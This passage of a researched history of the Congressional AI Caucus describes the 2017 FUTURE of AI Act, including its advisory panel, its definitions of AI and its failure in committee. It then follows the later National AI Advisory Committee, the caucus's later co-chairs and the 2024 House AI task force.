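The founders could answer that they also heard from academics, as the events with Saria and Danks show, and that they were willing to criticize a large technology company. In April 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Congress repeatedly that AI would help the company deal with fake news, hate speech and terrorist propaganda. On 13 April the caucus's co-chairs responded in a joint statement, *AI Caucus Co-Chairs*, that Facebook should give Congress more information about how it planned to use AI and what it was doing to keep that use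 unbiased and protect users' privacy.

Facebook belonged to the trade association whose president had stood beside Delaney the previous June, so the statement is some evidence of the co-chairs' independence. But Facebook was easy to criticize at the time, because it was under pressure from both parties over its handling of users' data. The co-chairs set no deadline, and no public reply from the company is known. They ended the statement by urging their colleagues to support the FUTURE of AI Act, which they had introduced in December.

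## From briefings to a bill, and what lasted of the founders' design

In June 2017, Delaney told reporters it was too early to discuss specific solutions. By October he was telling NPR about a bill in preparation. On 12 December, less than seven months after the caucus launched, he and Olson introduced the Fundamentally Understanding The Usability and Realistic Evolution of Artificial Intelligence Act, or FUTURE of AI Act.

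He had changed his mind less than one might think from the dates. The bill would have created a federal advisory committee, a panel of outside experts who advise a government department and cannot make rules, to study a long list of questions. It contained none of the remedies he had discussed over the summer, such as wage support and portable benefits.

At least one of the questions became milder during drafting. Axios' *A draft proposal would push government to reckon with AI* quoted a version that would have had the panel consider whether AI and robots "will have displaced more jobs than they have created by 2025." The introduced bill has the panel consider "whether and how" they will displace or create jobs, and how to make the most of any gains. The earlier wording would have pushed the experts toward a forecast that people could later check.

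Senators Maria Cantwell (D-Washington), Ed Markey (D-Massachusetts) and Todd Young (R-Indiana) introduced a companion bill the same day, according to the Congressional Record's *Introduction of Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2017). The House bill began with six cosponsors, and Olson was the only Republican. None of the six was among the five members who had joined the founders at the launch. The final count was six Democrats and two Republicans, according to ProPublica's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017*, so at most one of those five can have signed on later. The bill looks more like the co-chairs' project than the caucus's, although members often support bills without cosponsoring them.

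### What the bill would have done

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017) would have placed the panel under the secretary of commerce. The secretary would have appointed all 19 voting members, with advice from the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Five members would have come from universities and research, six from private industry, two from organized labor and six from civil society, including at least two from civil liberties or civil rights groups.

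Industry would therefore have held fewer than a third of the votes. This was a broader mix than the caucus had in its first year, when none of its known speakers represented a union or civil rights group.

Eight federal bodies, including the Labor and Justice departments and the Federal Trade Commission, would each have supplied at least one nonvoting member. The Defense Department was not on the list, though the commerce secretary could have added it. The bill included no question about weapons, a subject Delaney had raised with NPR in October. It mentioned cybersecurity once, as an area of government where AI might save money.

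The panel would have advised the secretary on ten subjects, including American competitiveness, retraining for displaced workers, ethics training for technologists, and who is responsible when an AI system breaks the law. It would also have studied twelve more specific questions, including whether AI was outpacing consumer protection laws and how to find and remove bias, both in training data and in the places where people use AI.

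The bill gave the committee 540 days from enactment to report to Congress and the secretary, who then had 90 days to send Congress any recommendations. Even if the bill had become law on the day it was introduced, the report would not have been due until June 2019. The bill set no deadline for appointing members, so slow appointments would have left less time for research.

The panel could have held hearings, taken testimony, issued reports and guidelines, and sent recommendations to Congress and federal agencies, but it could not have compelled witnesses or written regulations. Some descriptions at the time made the bill sound stronger. *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill to Further Understand and Promote Development* (2017), a joint press release from Senator Maria Cantwell's office and the other sponsors, claimed that the bill made the Commerce Department responsible for leading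 government policy on AI, though nothing in the bill's text does so.

The bill provided no new money either. The department would have paid for the panel out of its existing funds, and the panel could have raised up to half of its yearly spending from private donors. House rules prevented companies from funding the caucus, but companies could have helped pay for this panel, and the text does not exclude those that sell AI. The companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017), matches the House version on all these points.

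### How the bill defined AI

The bill defined AI broadly, in five overlapping parts: systems that work in unpredictable conditions "without significant human oversight" or learn from experience, systems that think like humans, systems that act like humans, techniques such as machine learning that approximate a cognitive task, and systems that act rationally to achieve goals. Under the first part, the more human-like a system is at its task, the more it counts as using AI. That is an odd test, since a program can play chess extremely well without playing like a person. The panel could have revised the definitions.

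The bill also separated narrow AI, which handles specific applications such as translation or driving, from artificial general intelligence, a "notional future" system at least as advanced as a person across "cognitive, emotional, and social behaviors." The panel was to advise on both. This went slightly further than the Obama White House, which had concluded a year earlier that fears about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. But general intelligence is not in any of the twelve study questions.

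A very similar definition became law in August 2018, in section 238 of the annual defense authorization act. It also has five parts and shares several phrases with the bill, including "cognitive architectures and neural networks." The act does not mention the bill, so it is unclear from the text alone where the act's drafters got the wording.

### Why a study panel suited the caucus

The bill's main purpose was education, which fitted the caucus motto, "Educate then Legislate." Delaney said it "starts the process, by bringing together experts and policymakers." The caucus already brought them together at its briefings, but it could not commission a study or hire a researcher. The panel would have had a year and a half and been required to put its findings in writing.

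The panel would have replaced only part of what Congress lost when it closed its technology office in 1995. That office worked for Congress, but a cabinet secretary would have chosen the panel's members. This answered Bob Palmer's old question about who would choose the scientists, though perhaps not in a way that a Congress wary of the executive branch would have liked.

People with different views could also easily support a study. In the joint release, Young said AI could "drastically boost our economy," while Markey warned of "potentially broad negative impacts on our workforce and our privacy." Neither had to concede the point, because the bill left it to the experts.

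The main weakness of the approach was that it would take time, when its own supporters thought the country was already falling behind. ITIF (2017), a technology policy think tank, welcomed the bill and noted that China, Canada and Japan already had national AI strategies. Delaney made the same comparison to Bloomberg Law in 2018, calling the lack of an American strategy "a huge problem." When asked, in effect, whether the country was late, he answered "Obviously," but he thought the strength of American companies would help the government catch up. Whether the country could safely wait 18 months for a study of what a strategy should contain depended on whether he was right about that.

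Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, planned a separate bill for an independent AI commission, according to *Support for Bills Establishing Oversight of AI Grows in Congress*, by the privacy group EPIC. EPIC described both his plan and the FUTURE of AI Act as oversight, although the act's panel could only advise.

### What happened to the bill

The House referred the bill to six committees. Energy and Commerce, where Olson sat, came first, followed by the committees for science, education, foreign affairs, the judiciary and government oversight. AI had been a good subject for a caucus because jurisdiction over it was split among committees, but that split also gave the bill more places to stall. ProPublica lists a referral to a consumer protection subcommittee on 15 December 2017, another to a research subcommittee on 22 May 2018, and no later action. The Senate bill never left the Commerce Committee,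 according to LegiScan's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017). Both bills expired when the 115th Congress ended in January 2019. Most bills end this way, so their failure is weak evidence of what other members thought of the idea.

Olson tried again in July 2020 with Jerry McNerney, Delaney's successor as co-chair. Their version would have had the National Science Foundation set up the panel to advise the president. The bill did not get past the House science committee, according to LegiScan's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2020*. Cantwell, Young and Markey got a little further with a new Senate version, which the Commerce Committee took up on 22 July. BSA (2020), a software trade association, welcomed this step.

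### The National AI Advisory Committee

Congress did create a national advisory committee on AI less than six months later, through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The act was part of the annual defense authorization bill, which became law on 1 January 2021. The table compares the panel in the 2017 bill with this committee, as described in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024).

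| | Panel in the 2017 bill | National AI Advisory Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Secretary of commerce | The president and the National AI Initiative Office |
| Members | 19 voting members | 9 to 35 |
| Seats reserved for labor | Two | None |
| Reports | One, within 540 days | The first within a year, then at least every three years |
| In-person or remote meetings | At least two in person a year, plus remote meetings every two months | At least two a year, in either form |
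| Power to make rules | None | None |

The secretary of commerce appoints the members, as in the 2017 bill, but security has a much larger place in the newer committee. The commerce secretary had to consult the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence when establishing the committee. It also has a subcommittee on law enforcement, whose subjects include facial recognition.

Parts of the two texts are nearly the same. Both lists of duties mention responsibility for legal violations "by an artificial intelligence system" and the "compatibility of international regulations." Both also name "health care, cybersecurity, infrastructure, and disaster recovery" as areas where AI could help government. These matches suggest that someone reused the wording of the FUTURE of AI Act or one of its later versions, but the statute gives no source.

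The documented history leads to other bills, so it would go too far to call the committee a product of Delaney and Olson's bill. The Computing Research Association's *Update on AI Bills in Congress* (2020) reports that the House added to the defense legislation a bill from its science committee that a research roadmap by computer scientists had heavily influenced. The *Artificial Intelligence Caucus* page from Senator Martin Heinrich's office credits the part of the law that created the committee to a Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act.

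In 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee passed a bill by Cantwell and Young to support AI research and testing, which built on recommendations from the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), according to the Senate committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*. The caucus founders had wanted roughly this sequence, with expert advice followed by a bill, but the bill did not become law. By July 2026 the advisory committee had no meetings scheduled and its current membership list was available only by email request, according to NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page.

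### The caucus after Delaney

Delaney left Congress in January 2019, and McNerney replaced him as the Democratic co-chair. Pete Olson's office had announced the previous month that Olson would stay on as co-chair. McNerney estimated that about 15 members attended an average meeting of the Congressional AI Caucus, more than twice its known membership at the launch, and said that staff filled the room even on days when members usually fly home. This is a co-chair's own account, but it suggests that the briefings had drawn an audience.

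By then both co-chairs were also working on legislation. Olson had a bill to help federal agencies work together on AI instead of duplicating work. McNerney was promoting the AI in Government Act, which would create a center of AI expertise for federal agencies and help them hire specialists. That bill became law in December 2020 as part of a large spending act.

Senator Martin Heinrich's office lists the same act among 15 Senate AI Caucus bills that it says have become law. Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, founded that separate group in 2019 with Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican. Neither it nor the House caucus can pass legislation, so the 15 are bills that the Senate group's members worked on, sometimes with House members such as McNerney.

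After Olson left Congress in January 2021, Anthony Gonzalez, an Ohio Republican, became McNerney's co-chair. Vote Smart's *Congressional AI Caucus Co-Chairs Announce Vice Chairs and New Core Initiative* shows that the co-chairs added two vice chairs, Michael McCaul of Texas and Anna Eshoo, one of the caucus's first members. They also started AI Across America, a series of forums with the nonprofit SeedAI, to bring AI education and research to more communities. The forums considerably widened the caucus's audience, since the founders had concentrated on teaching people in Washington.

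### The 2024 task force and the caucus today

On 20 February 2024, Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, created a House task force on AI and each appointed 12 members. Many of them already belonged to the caucus, according to DLA Piper's *US House of Representatives launches AI Task Force* (2024). They included caucus co-chair Eshoo and co-vice chair Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. The task force's two leaders, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, were also caucus members. Lieu had cosponsored the FUTURE of AI Act on the day it was introduced.

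Leaders of both parties backed the task force and expected a report with policy proposals. It produced a 273-page report with more than 80 recommendations, according to Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group's recs* (2025). Like the panel Delaney and Olson had wanted, the task force studied AI before recommending laws, but its members were legislators, who could introduce the resulting bills themselves. In mid-2025, Beyer said it was still uncertain whether the House would set up a successor.

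The caucus has continued with four chairs, two from each party: Beyer, Obernolte, McCaul and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat. The Committee on House Administration listed all four in April 2025 and again in its *119th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2026), updated on 2 February. Neither the lists nor the caucus's home page gives a membership figure, so the group's current size is unclear.

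The chairs' recent work is easier to see in their own bills. In March 2025, Beyer and Obernolte introduced the CREATE AI Act, which would make permanent a national program that gives researchers access to tools for building AI. On 27 April 2026, Obernolte and Lieu introduced the American Leadership in AI Act. The act combines more than 20 proposals and draws on the task force's report, according to *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Representative Ted Lieu, 2026). The proposals cover AI standards, research, the government's use of AI, support for workers, and crimes committed with AI.
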